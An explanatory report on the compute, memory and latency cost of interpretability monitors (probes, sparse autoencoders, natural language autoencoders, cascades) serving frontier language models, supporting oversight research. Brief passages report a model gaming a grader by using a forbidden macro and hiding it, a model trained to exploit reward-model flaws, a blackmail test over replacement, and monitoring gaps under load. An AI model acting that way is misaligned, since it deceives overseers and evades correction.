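# Would frontier AI developers accept the running cost of interpretability monitors?

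## What a monitor adds to the cost of serving a model

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI serve their large language models from data centres, using accelerators, the specialised processors (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. To produce text, a model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a long vector of numbers for that token, and these vectors are the model's activations. An interpretability monitor is any system that reads activations while the model is in use, to detect misuse by a customer or misbehaviour by the model. Misuse here mostly means seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, often through a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's training to refuse such requests.

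Developers like interpretability monitors partly because they read activations that the server has to compute anyway. Reading them still takes computation, memory and time that could have gone to serving more customers. Whether a developer will accept the cost depends a good deal on which of these runs short first, which in turn depends on how serving works.

### One request through the server

A server handles a request to a language model in two phases. The first, prefill, runs all the prompt's tokens through the model in parallel and stores, for each token at each layer, the data that later tokens will need for attention (the operation by which a model relates one token to another). This stored data is called the KV cache. The second phase, decode, generates the response one token at a time, re-reading the model's weights and the whole cache at each step. Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues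 (2026), in *GAUSS*, their account of a serving simulator at Microsoft, explain that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic limits the speed of decode. The arithmetic units therefore have spare capacity during decode, so a monitor that adds a few multiplications there may add less time than a count of operations suggests, and one that adds memory traffic may add more.

Servers process requests from many users in a batch, because reading all the weights to produce a single token would be wasteful. Each pass over the weights then produces one token for every user in the batch. Under continuous batching, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join it after every step. Memory usually limits the batch size, because each user's KV cache takes up memory and grows with the conversation. A monitor that occupies accelerator memory therefore reduces the number of users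 who fit in a batch, even if it does almost no arithmetic.

Users notice two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the prompt to receiving the first token, and *Crossflow* (2026), a paper on scheduling prefill and decode, counts any time in the queue as part of it. Inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one generated token and the next. Reducing one delay can increase the other. If the server runs a long prefill all at once, every request already in decode waits until it ends. Chunked prefill splits the prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside decode work. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that other users then keep receiving tokens, but more slowly, and the new request's first token comes somewhat later. A monitor that lengthens prefill can therefore also slow responses already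 being generated for other users.

Servers also save work when many prompts begin the same way. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, compares incoming prompts with stored ones block by block and reuses the KV cache wherever they match. The server does not recompute activations for the reused part, so a monitor has none to read there. The operator must either store the monitor's earlier results with the cache or leave that part unmonitored.

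Delay also grows faster than work. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat prefill as a single first-come, first-served queue with random arrivals, for which the mean wait is

E[W] = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the arrival rate, S the time a request takes to serve and ρ = λE[S] the share of capacity in use. Say a monitor lengthens every service time by 5%. With the server half busy, the mean wait rises by about 16%. At 90% load it doubles, because the spare capacity in the denominator falls from 10% to 5.5%. A real fleet is messier than one queue, but the same monitor will generally cost users more time at the busiest hour than in the middle of the night.

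### Where a monitor can attach

A monitor is usually cheapest to run inside the forward pass, the model's own computation through its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the server multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weblog Astral Codex Ten describes this as finding the direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept and checking how closely the current activations point that way. It adds that a probe's quality is limited by its training examples.

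A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a larger network that represents an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. People can label many of these features in words, so a monitor that reads them instead of the raw activation makes decisions that are easier to check. However, the developer must also store and run the SAE's encoder. For Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, an SAE with 16,384 features takes about 113 MiB of weights for one layer, and each of the 42 layers needs its own.

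Collecting activations can add more overhead than classifying them. Serving software normally overwrites activations as soon as the next layer has used them. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that can save selected internal states for later analysis. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), Yu, Xiong and colleagues set an earlier version of that plug-in to copy every layer's activations to the host computer's memory. Even at one request per second, the median time to first token (TTFT) was ten to fifteen times the normal figure, because the model had to stop for each copy. Their own library copies activations in the background and added about 6% overhead in moderate online serving. Neither figure includes the overhead of running a classifier.

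Without interpretability monitors, a developer would use monitors that read text rather than the model's activations. One kind is an external classifier, a separate language model that reads an exchange and scores it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) guarded Claude Opus 4 with a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, which saw the user's prompt and scored the answer in batches of tokens as it appeared. Another kind is a chain-of-thought monitor, a model that reads another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so its cost grows with the length of the reasoning as well as the answer.

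A monitor can also work from stored logs after the conversation is over. Users don't wait for it, and the operator can run it when the accelerators are less busy, but it cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Activation logs are also much larger than text logs. One vector from each layer of Gemma-2-9B, at two bytes per number, takes roughly 300 kB per token, and exporting that much data soon saturates the link between accelerator and host. When Yu and colleagues tried to export everything their library could capture during prefill, run time rose to several times normal, and they reduced it by not recording some requests.

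A cascade runs a cheap monitor on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The share of traffic passed on is the escalation rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a cascade that uses a probe with two thresholds. The cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and calls a language model only when the score falls in between.

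### Four costs that do not move together

A monitor can require extra computation, take up accelerator memory and add latency. The memory holds the monitor's own weights and any data it must store about each request. The added latency can be in the time to first token (TTFT) or the time between tokens (ITL). All three can cost the operator money, through more accelerators, more storage or lost business.

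In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 linear probes beside Gemma-2-9B on one 80 GB GPU, with each probe reading all 42 layers and averaging over the prompt. In the most obvious design, the server keeps every layer's activations until the forward pass ends, then applies the probes. The probes' weights took up 287 MiB, less than 0.5% of the GPU's memory, but with this design the memory available for KV cache fell to 76.5% of the unmonitored server's, and throughput fell to 85.1%.

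They then applied the same probes layer by layer, as the model ran. Averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as scoring the average vector, so the server can discard each vector and keep one running number per probe. That cut the stored state from 588 KiB per request to 3.9 KiB. KV-cache capacity recovered to 99.3% and throughput to 95.8%. The probes had random weights, which is adequate for measuring overhead but not detection. The throughput runs had prefix caching switched off.

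When the probes read only the prompt's last token, the layer-by-layer design again left more room for the KV cache (99.4%, against 94.8% for the design that waits), but it raised the 99th-percentile time per output token by more (10.3% against 4.5%). These results come from one model on one card, and the gap may not carry over to other hardware. Still, an operator short of memory could reasonably choose the layer-by-layer design, while one that has promised strict response times could choose the design that waits.

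The added cost depends on how much of the accelerators' capacity is already in use. If they run at full capacity, a drop to 85.1% of the original throughput means the developer needs about 17.5% more accelerators to serve the same traffic, and a drop to 95.8% means about 4.4% more. If they have spare capacity, the developer spends nothing extra until demand exceeds the reduced throughput.

### What an overhead is a percentage of

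The most useful baseline for a developer's budget is the cost of serving the model without a monitor. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses this baseline. It reports that a probe on the company's Ling-3.0-flash model added less than 0.5% to inter-token latency, the time between output tokens. That figure excludes any delay before the first token. When the probe also ran during prefill (the processing of the prompt), the time to first token rose by an average of between 0.9% and 2.3%, though the measurements were quite noisy.

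Other papers compare a new monitor with an old one. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final cascade uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, and about 40 times less than a single classifier that used 50% more than the previous generation. Neither number is a share of the cost of serving Claude. They do cite one such share, 23%, from earlier work at Anthropic by Sharma and colleagues. Multiplying 23% by 3.5% to get an overhead of 0.8% would be unreliable, because the two figures evidently involve different older systems, which may not have cost the same to run. The system with the 23% overhead refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the previous-generation system in the comparison refused 0.073%.

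Kramár and colleagues compare their monitors with a separate language-model classifier. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the classifier, and a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. How much a cascade adds to the cost of serving a model depends on the cost of the classifier. They note that using a model as capable as the one being served to monitor every interaction could double the total cost. A cascade at a fiftieth of that monitor's cost would add 2% to the cost of serving, or 0.2% if the classifier cost a tenth as much as the served model.

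A monitor's relative overhead also depends on the size of the served model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), probes on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters left peak memory at 6.5 to 7.0 GB, while a separate guard model in front of it brought the total to between 8.0 and 22.8 GB. The largest guard had 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the served model. The same guard would add proportionally little to the memory used by a frontier model, so replacing it with a probe would save a much smaller percentage.

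### What it means to accept a monitor

Running a monitor in a test commits a developer to very little. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a linear probe in its trials of Claude Mythos Preview to estimate how often the model registered that it was in a test (between 8% and 17% of the time). The running cost hardly mattered because no customer was waiting. A shadow deployment goes further, because the monitor runs on real traffic, though nobody acts on the results. Cunningham and colleagues ran one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. Research papers and the system cards published with new models offer plenty of evidence that developers accept monitors in this limited sense, but this shows only that a company was willing to pay for a trial.

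Running a monitor on all public traffic means paying for it on every request, including at peak hours. Arithmetic and benchmarks can establish what that would cost, but only records of live systems show that somebody pays it. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is evidence from a live system, but the statement doesn't specify how much of the traffic the probes cover or what happens when one fires. A company's written commitments and the rules that bind it also matter, since they can oblige it to keep a monitor running after its initial interest fades.

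A monitor that blocks answers also turns away some customers by mistake, a cost that accelerator benchmarks don't measure. In the Anthropic design, a single flag stops the rest of an answer, and a long answer gives a probe thousands of chances to raise one wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so that one stray spike does not end a conversation. Their shadow deployment flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. The system of Sharma and colleagues refused about one in 260, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this rate and the 23% overhead limited its prospects for deployment. Production refusal rates and published blocking policies are the direct evidence on this cost. Detection experiments also matter more here than elsewhere, because the error rate determines how many legitimate users lose their answers. Blocking also leaves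 less room for delay. If a monitor can only score complete responses, the server must either hold back the whole answer until the monitor has finished or withdraw text that the user has already read.

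## What arithmetic predicts for each kind of monitor

The served model's parameter count, number of layers and activation width are enough to roughly estimate a monitor's running cost. Developers do not publish these figures for their frontier models, so this section uses Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as a stand-in. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion parameters plus 1.4 billion in the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors, so the parameter count N is about 27 billion.

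For each token, each of the model's N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2N = 54 billion FLOPs (floating-point operations). This omits attention, which takes more computation as the context grows. Gemma 3 limits that growth because five of every six layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. At the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, attention would add about 22 billion FLOPs per token. A monitor that uses a fixed amount of computation per token therefore accounts for a smaller share of the total in very long conversations.

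### Probes and external classifiers

A linear probe that reads a vector of width d at each of L layers needs 2Ld FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula to Gemma 3 27B with L = 46 and d = 4,096, and get about 377,000 FLOPs. Those dimensions are wrong, since Google's configuration file for the model lists 62 layers of width 5,376. The previous generation's 27B model, Gemma 2, has 46 layers, but its width is 4,608. The figure of 4,096 matches the combined width of the attention heads in both models, which may be where it came from.

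With the correct dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 FLOPs, 1.8 times the paper's figure. That is 0.0012% of the FLOPs needed to serve the model, so the paper's conclusion that a probe's marginal cost is effectively zero still holds. Running a thousand such probes, each detecting something different, would add 1.2% to the FLOPs needed to serve the model.

An external classifier with N′ parameters uses 2N′ FLOPs for each token it reads. Cunningham and colleagues compare the probe with Gemma 3 4B, which needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token. That is 15% of the compute needed to serve the 27B model and 12,000 times the compute needed for the corrected probe. A chain-of-thought monitor also uses 2N′ FLOPs for each token it reads, plus another 2N′ for each token of any reasoning it writes itself.

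The 15% figure applies to a classifier that reads each token once and keeps its own KV cache. Suppose a prompt and its answer have 1,000 tokens each, and the classifier checks the answer after every 50 tokens. Without a cache, it would reread everything from the beginning at each check, for a total of 30,500 tokens instead of 2,000, and would cost more than twice as much to run as the model it monitors. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with making such continuous checks feasible.

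### Sparse autoencoders

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family. The encoder of each one computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where x is an activation vector of width d, W_enc is a matrix with one row for each of the m features, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and σ sets to zero every feature that falls below its threshold. A decoder then rebuilds x from the features. The decoder is necessary for training, but a monitor can do without it.

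Each feature requires d multiplications and d additions, so the encoder uses 2dm FLOPs per token at each layer. Only a few features are active, but identifying them requires computing all of them. Sparsity therefore makes the result easier to read but does not reduce computation at this stage.

An encoder with m = 65,536 features at one layer adds 1.3% to the FLOPs for serving Gemma 3 27B and takes up 0.7 GB. Encoders of that size at all 62 layers would add 81% and take up 44 GB. For this model, McDougall and colleagues released encoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 features at every layer, but released the 65,536-feature size only at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A monitor reading those four layers would add 5.2% and take up 2.8 GB.

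| Monitor on Gemma 3 27B | FLOPs per token | Share of the FLOPs for serving | Extra weights, at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all 62 layers | 0.67 million | 0.001% | 0.67 MB |
| 1,000 such probes | 0.67 billion | 1.2% | 0.67 GB |
| SAE encoder, 16,384 features, one layer | 0.18 billion | 0.3% | 0.18 GB |
| The same at all 62 layers | 10.9 billion | 20% | 10.9 GB |
| SAE encoder, 65,536 features, one layer | 0.70 billion | 1.3% | 0.70 GB |
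| The same at all 62 layers | 43.7 billion | 81% | 43.7 GB |
| SAE encoder, 262,144 features, one layer | 2.8 billion | 5.2% | 2.8 GB |
| The same at all 62 layers | 175 billion | 323% | 175 GB |
| 4-billion-parameter external classifier | 8 billion | 15% | 8 GB |

Encoders at every layer need as much arithmetic as the model itself once m, the number of features per layer, reaches N/(Ld), which is about 81,000 here. The threshold is lower for a mixture-of-experts model, which does less arithmetic per token for its width because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

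A monitor that relies on only a few features doesn't have to compute the rest. Spanioli and David built small logical rules for Gemma-2-9B that used an average of 3.8 features each. At one layer of that model, a full encoder with 16,384 features needs about 59 million multiply-and-add steps per token, while 3.8 features need about 14,000. On Gemma 3 27B, each feature requires about 10,750 FLOPs and takes up about as many bytes, so a thousand selected features would add 0.02% to the FLOPs for serving and take up 11 MB. But if investigators later want to know about a feature that nobody selected, the server will not have computed it. Only experiments can show how well such small selections detect anything.

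### Why extra weights can cost more than their arithmetic

A monitor's share of FLOPs equals its share of running cost only when arithmetic limits the server. This is roughly true of prefill, but memory traffic usually limits decode.

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has roughly 80 GB of memory and can perform roughly 1,000 trillion FLOPs and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second. At every decode step it has to read all 54 GB of Gemma's weights, which takes about 16 milliseconds however many users share the step. The arithmetic for 32 users takes less than 2 milliseconds. Each weight occupies two bytes and requires two FLOPs per user, so the arithmetic would take as long as the reading only at about 300 users.

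Reading a monitor's weights also takes longer than the arithmetic that uses them. For 32 users, a single-layer encoder with 65,536 features requires about 0.02 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, but reading its weights takes 0.2 milliseconds. The monitor would therefore add time to each step even if idle arithmetic units did all its arithmetic, and an estimate based on arithmetic alone would be too low by a factor of ten.

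The more serious loss is in the number of users served at once. Once the model is loaded, the accelerator has 26 GB left for KV caches. If the caches fill that space, each step reads all 80 GB of memory in about 24 milliseconds. A monitor's weights displace cache of the same size, so each step takes the same time but serves fewer users. Encoders with 16,384 features at all 62 layers take up 10.9 GB, or 42% of the cache space. The server then produces 42% fewer tokens per second, so the developer needs about 72% more accelerators for the same traffic, compared with the 20% estimated from the FLOP count. The single-layer encoder with 65,536 features requires 2.8% more accelerators, compared with a FLOP-based estimate of 1.3%. A probe takes up 0.67 MB, which displaces almost no cache.

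In general, a monitor with weights of size w displaces a share w/(M − W) of the users, where M is the accelerator's memory and W is the size of the model's weights. Its share of the FLOPs is w/W. The FLOP count therefore understates the share of users displaced when the free memory, M − W, is smaller than the model, and overstates it when the free memory is larger. With two accelerators for each copy of the model, 106 GB would be free, and the same encoders at all 62 layers would displace only about 10% of users. The share displaced thus depends a good deal on how much memory the developer's servers have left after loading the model, which outsiders rarely know.

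Moving the encoders to a separate accelerator would free the memory, but Spanioli and David point out that the server would then have to send the activations there.

### Storing activations

One activation vector of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers and takes up 10.8 kB at two bytes per number. The vectors from all 62 layers take up 0.67 MB per token, while the token itself takes a few bytes as text. In a long conversation, the KV cache grows by only about 82 kB per token, because 52 of the layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens. If a server kept every activation for a monitor, the activations would use up memory about eight times as fast as the KV cache.

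A single conversation at the model's 128,000-token limit would produce more than 85 GB of activations, more than the total memory of the accelerator described above. One layer's activations would take up about 1.4 GB. At a million tokens, well beyond this model's limit, they would take up 10.8 GB.

Moving the data off the accelerator still leaves a large volume to handle elsewhere. At full arithmetic speed, the same accelerator could process up to 18,500 prompt tokens per second. That would produce about 12 GB of activations per second, or a petabyte per day, and a large service has thousands of accelerators.

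A monitor that covers all traffic therefore has to run during the forward pass and keep only a summary afterwards. For a probe, the summary can be a single running number. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's score over a window of 16 tokens in training, but doing this in live use would mean storing 16 scores per conversation. In live use they therefore switch to an exponential moving average, where the server blends each new score into the old average and then discards the score.

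Developers who want to study activations later can also store the text and run the model over it again, which takes about as many FLOPs as processing the text the first time. Doing this for 1% of traffic adds about 1% to the FLOPs used for serving.

### Natural language autoencoders

The most expensive way to read activations is to have a language model describe them in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that uses three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the first in place of a token and writes an explanation of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. After training, only the verbalizer has to run to produce an explanation.

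The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model it describes, so each token it writes takes another 2N FLOPs. An explanation of k tokens therefore takes k times as much compute as processing the token it explains. With k = 100, each explanation takes 5.4 trillion FLOPs on Gemma 3 27B, and explaining every token would multiply the compute needed for serving about a hundredfold. A k of 100 is a favourable assumption, since Anthropic writes that each explanation takes hundreds of tokens, and the full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), puts the limit just under 500. The verbalizer also needs a second full set of weights, 54 GB in this example, and all its writing is decode work.

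All this gives a reading of only one layer, and the choice of layer can matter. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model (the system that scores answers during training). Explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned these flaws, while those from two-thirds of the way through did not but often mentioned particular habits the flaws had produced. A developer who wanted to cover both layers would have to train and run two verbalizers.

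Explaining only a sample of tokens reduces the cost in proportion. If the verbalizer explains a fraction f of all tokens, it raises the cost of serving by a fraction k × f, so with k = 100, a budget of 1% of that cost pays for explaining one token in 10,000. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check the explanations for signs of suspicion. If each explanation is 100 tokens long, the verbalizer writes 5,000 tokens per response, two and a half times the length of a 2,000-token answer, not counting the grader.

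Sparse sampling can also miss important information. In one test, where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, the explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers attribute this to the sampling, because the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens. They found that even explanations of tokens near those mentions left the suspicion out.

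Anthropic has used the method mainly in audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where a small number of transcripts can be worth a lot of computation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations indicated that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker, which led researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, but Mythos Preview used one and added a variable indicating that it had not. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

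The method has also produced statistics on how often a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the method detected this suspicion 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. On a sample of real conversations from users who had opted in to training, the figure was below 1%. Both figures come from chosen samples, and the results weren't needed immediately.

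The explanations also contain false statements, and some invent details that do not appear in the transcript, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them with other methods. An operator who blocked answers based on one explanation would have no time for such checks. Anthropic calls the method impractical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, and the arithmetic supports that by a wide margin.

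### Cascades

If the two stages of a cascade cost c1 and c2 per token and the escalation rate is e, then n tokens cost n × c1 + e × n × c2 in total, and the average per token is

cost = c1 + e × c2.

In an invented example, the all-layer probe checks all traffic and escalates 5% of it to the 4-billion-parameter classifier. As shares of the FLOPs for serving Gemma 3 27B, c1 is 0.001% and c2 is 15%, so the cascade uses 0.001% + 5% × 15%, or about 0.75%. Nearly all of that comes from the classifier, so a probe that used a tenth of the compute would save almost nothing, while a more accurate probe that escalated half as much traffic would cut the total by about half.

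If a classifier with a billion parameters replaced the probe as the first stage, it would add 3.7% on its own and bring the total to about 4.5%. Reducing escalations would then make little difference.

The formula closely matches the figures that Cunningham and colleagues report for two of their systems. In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a classifier that cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With c2 as the unit, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as they report. The later system uses a probe as the first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If the probe's cost is negligible, the formula gives a total of 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than the earlier cascade's, and they report a roughly eightfold reduction.

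The formula works that well only if escalated conversations resemble the rest. When a probe fires late in a long conversation, the second stage has to read everything that came before, so e should be a share of tokens rather than of requests. e is also an average, and the escalation rate rises during a wave of jailbreak attempts or, if the monitor screens for biological weapons, during a busy week for biology students. The second stage then needs more capacity, and a developer who provisions for the average will have to delay some answers or let some through unchecked.

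### What the arithmetic leaves out

These counts exclude the time spent moving data, and Yu and colleagues explain why that can take longer than the computation. A modern server records the operations for a decode step in advance, and the accelerator replays them without waiting for instructions from the host computer. If a monitor stops the model to copy activations to the host, the server can no longer replay the recording, and every step slows down.

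Copying in the background avoids this until the link to the host is saturated. An operator who uses Yu and colleagues' library must then either slow the model down or discard some of the data. Discarding data is reasonable in a research tool, but for a misuse monitor that depends on exported activations, it means some conversations go unmonitored, and these would tend to be the ones at the busiest times.

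Software also limits what a monitor can read. To save time, compilers merge several operations into one and never write the intermediate results to memory. Reading one of those results forces the accelerator to write it out. Yu and colleagues found that most of their observation points left the model's output identical to the last bit, but reading two of the inputs to attention changed it slightly at 16-bit precision. They could not read the attention scores, because the merged attention routine never stores them. A monitor that needed the scores would require a rewritten routine, which would not show up in a FLOP count. The activations passed from layer to layer, which most probes and SAEs read, could be read without changing the output.

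Monitors also need software to capture and export activations. Yu and colleagues wrote about 10,500 lines of code for this, not including any classifier, and their library works with two serving programs. A frontier developer would have to fit something similar into its own serving system and keep it working as that system changes.

Monitors usually need retraining when the model changes, because a probe or an SAE trained on one model's activations will not generally fit another's. Retraining a probe is cheap. McDougall and colleagues describe a full set of SAEs as costly to train by comparison, and a natural language autoencoder requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. Developers pay these costs per model rather than per token, so those with the most traffic pay the least per token.

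A newer underlying model and better software can also lower a monitor's running cost, beyond what a change of method saves. Cunningham and colleagues used both to cut the cost of their exchange classifier to about a third, before they added a first stage or a probe.

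## What benchmarks of serving software measure

To benchmark a monitor, engineers send the same requests through a server with and without it and compare speed and capacity. The difference includes overhead that a count of operations leaves out, such as moving data and starting each additional operation on the accelerator. In tests that several teams published in 2026, a light monitor typically slowed a well-built server by a few percent or less, while the tools researchers normally use to read activations often more than doubled the time per token. The running cost therefore depends a good deal on how a developer's engineers extract the activations.

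### Why research tools are slow

Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming framework that lets a researcher attach a function, called a hook, to any module of a model. The hook runs whenever the module finishes running. Hooks run on the host computer, so the accelerator cannot replay its recorded decode step, and the model usually pauses while the hook copies the activations out.

Yu and colleagues separated the two delays on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. Ordinary hooks caused both delays, adding 114% to prefill time and 117% to the time for a decode step. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run models, can return activations without hooks. This method hardly disturbs the computation but still has to wait for the copy, and it added 106% to prefill and only 11% to decode. A stripped-down version of Yu and colleagues'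 own library, which ran its capture code on the host, added 22% to prefill and 64% to decode, nearly all from slower computation. The main problem is waiting for copies in prefill, where the model produces activations for thousands of tokens at once, and losing the recorded step in decode, where each step is short.

Other tools are also slow. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, tested two popular research libraries, NNsight and TransformerLens, on Llama-3.1-8B. They used each library for steering, which here meant adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. NNsight raised the mean inter-token latency (ITL) by 154% and TransformerLens by 443%. Features built into commercial-grade serving programs can be slow too. Yu and colleagues used a debugging mode in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM that exports activations, and measured 9.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-4B, against 4.5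 for an unmonitored vLLM server.

A commercial developer would be unlikely to serve customers this way. These slowdowns seem to result mainly from unoptimized software, so they are weak evidence of the running cost of monitoring itself.

### Exporting activations or reading them in place

Yu and colleagues' full library includes the capture in the recorded step. When the model reaches an observation point, the accelerator copies the activation into a ring buffer reserved in its own memory. Once it reaches the end of the buffer, it starts overwriting from the beginning. A separate thread on the host empties the buffer while the model keeps running.

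One benchmark tested a library that exports vectors from a model's layers. The offline test ran 500 requests from public chat logs through three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using one H100. Exporting one vector per layer, plus the model's final outputs, added between 1.0% and 3.3% to the cost of running the unmonitored model. Exporting seven vectors per layer added between 0.4% and 6.8%, while PyTorch hooks at the same points added between 34% and 60%. In live serving with vLLM, the library added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, that time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

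The buffer also takes memory from the KV cache. On Qwen3-14B, a 2 GB buffer cut the largest batch that fitted on the H100 from 124 requests to 116, and each step took 3.7% longer. Together, the smaller batch and slower steps would reduce a full server's output by about 10%, much more than the delay alone would. Overhead is far higher once the link to the host is saturated. In a test that ran only prefill and exported 325 sets of values per pass, including attention scores, overhead reached 575% to 726%. Recording only some of the requests reduced overhead from 692% to 56%.

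A developer who exported activations would still have to pay for somewhere to score them.

ORIGAMI, an extension of vLLM by Blum and colleagues, avoids most of the export by running the monitor on the accelerator. An engineer writes a few lines stating which layer to read, what to compute and under what condition. ORIGAMI then inserts that computation at the right point in the recorded step. Only the results, typically a few bytes per request, leave the accelerator. They are sent between steps, when the server has to communicate with the host anyway. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B this way raised mean ITL by 1.2%.

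Blum and colleagues ran nine published interpretability methods on open models of 8 to 123 billion parameters. They used Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, with two accelerators for most models and eight for the largest. Each run sent 250 prompts, with 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens each, and no limit on the arrival rate, so the server was always full. Running one method at a time reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. Seven of the methods steer the model, and the other two only read from it. A hallucination probe that reads a single layer was among the methods that reduced throughput least, so the average probably overstates how much a simple probe would reduce it. The measurements are also too imprecise to resolve very small effects. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some of the methods than without them, which they attribute to a change in memory layout.

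ORIGAMI can also read attention scores while using a fast attention routine. Yu and colleagues' library can capture the scores only if the model runs a slower routine that stores them, as it did in the overload test. Blum and colleagues instead rewrote the fast routine to save only scores above a chosen threshold. The scores that one token gives to all earlier tokens sum to one, so at a threshold of 0.01 the routine saves at most 100 of them, however long the conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, the new routine raised mean ITL by 4.9% and reduced throughput by 5.2%. Recomputing the scores separately raised ITL by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%. A monitor that reads attention scores is therefore practical, though it slows the model more than one that reads the activations passed between layers.

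### One probe at a time

The overhead test in Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* comes closest to measuring a plain misuse monitor in live use. The probe, a small attention block followed by a linear classifier, reads three layers of Ling-3.0-flash. It scores the response for harmful content and hallucination at every token, and also classifies the user's intent. The test used prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens, with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. The team repeated every measurement over eight rounds and compared the monitored and unmonitored servers within each round.

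When the probe ran only during decode, it added 0.18% to ITL with one request at a time and 0.45% with 32 at a time. The team concludes that the overhead does not grow with load. The second estimate is more than double the first, but the standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.18 percentage points, so the rise could be partly noise. The test also stopped at 32 requests, and a busy commercial server may well run larger batches.

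The increase in time to first token (TTFT) when the probe also runs during prefill is harder to measure. The highest average, 2.25% at two simultaneous requests, has a standard deviation of 4.86 percentage points, so it is not distinguishable from zero. In the steadier measurements, at 1, 8 and 32 requests, the increase was between 0.9% and 1.3%. TTFT also appeared 1.9% shorter with the decode-only probe at four requests, which indicates the level of noise, because that probe does not run until after the first token.

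Despite its low overhead, the probe seems to detect unsafe content about as well as separate guard models, at least on public benchmarks. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.873 across eight benchmarks of unsafe responses, compared with 0.860 for the best guard model in the comparison. On unsafe prompts, the best guard model scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.871 to 0.867. The probe also flagged only about 0.01% of the answers to harmless requests, such as mathematics and programming problems, but harmless requests about biology or security would be a harder test for false alarms. Ant Group trained the probe partly on the training portions of public safety datasets, which may help it on related tests.

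The team chose three layers because adding more increased memory use and delay for marginal gains. Going from one layer to three raised the area under the curve for response safety (the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe response above a random safe one) from 0.965 to 0.968.

Some probes need to run only once per request. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that reads every layer at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a web search. The server then begins the model's answer with a sentence that steers the model towards or away from using one. The researchers tested this on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and report an overhead of less than a millisecond.

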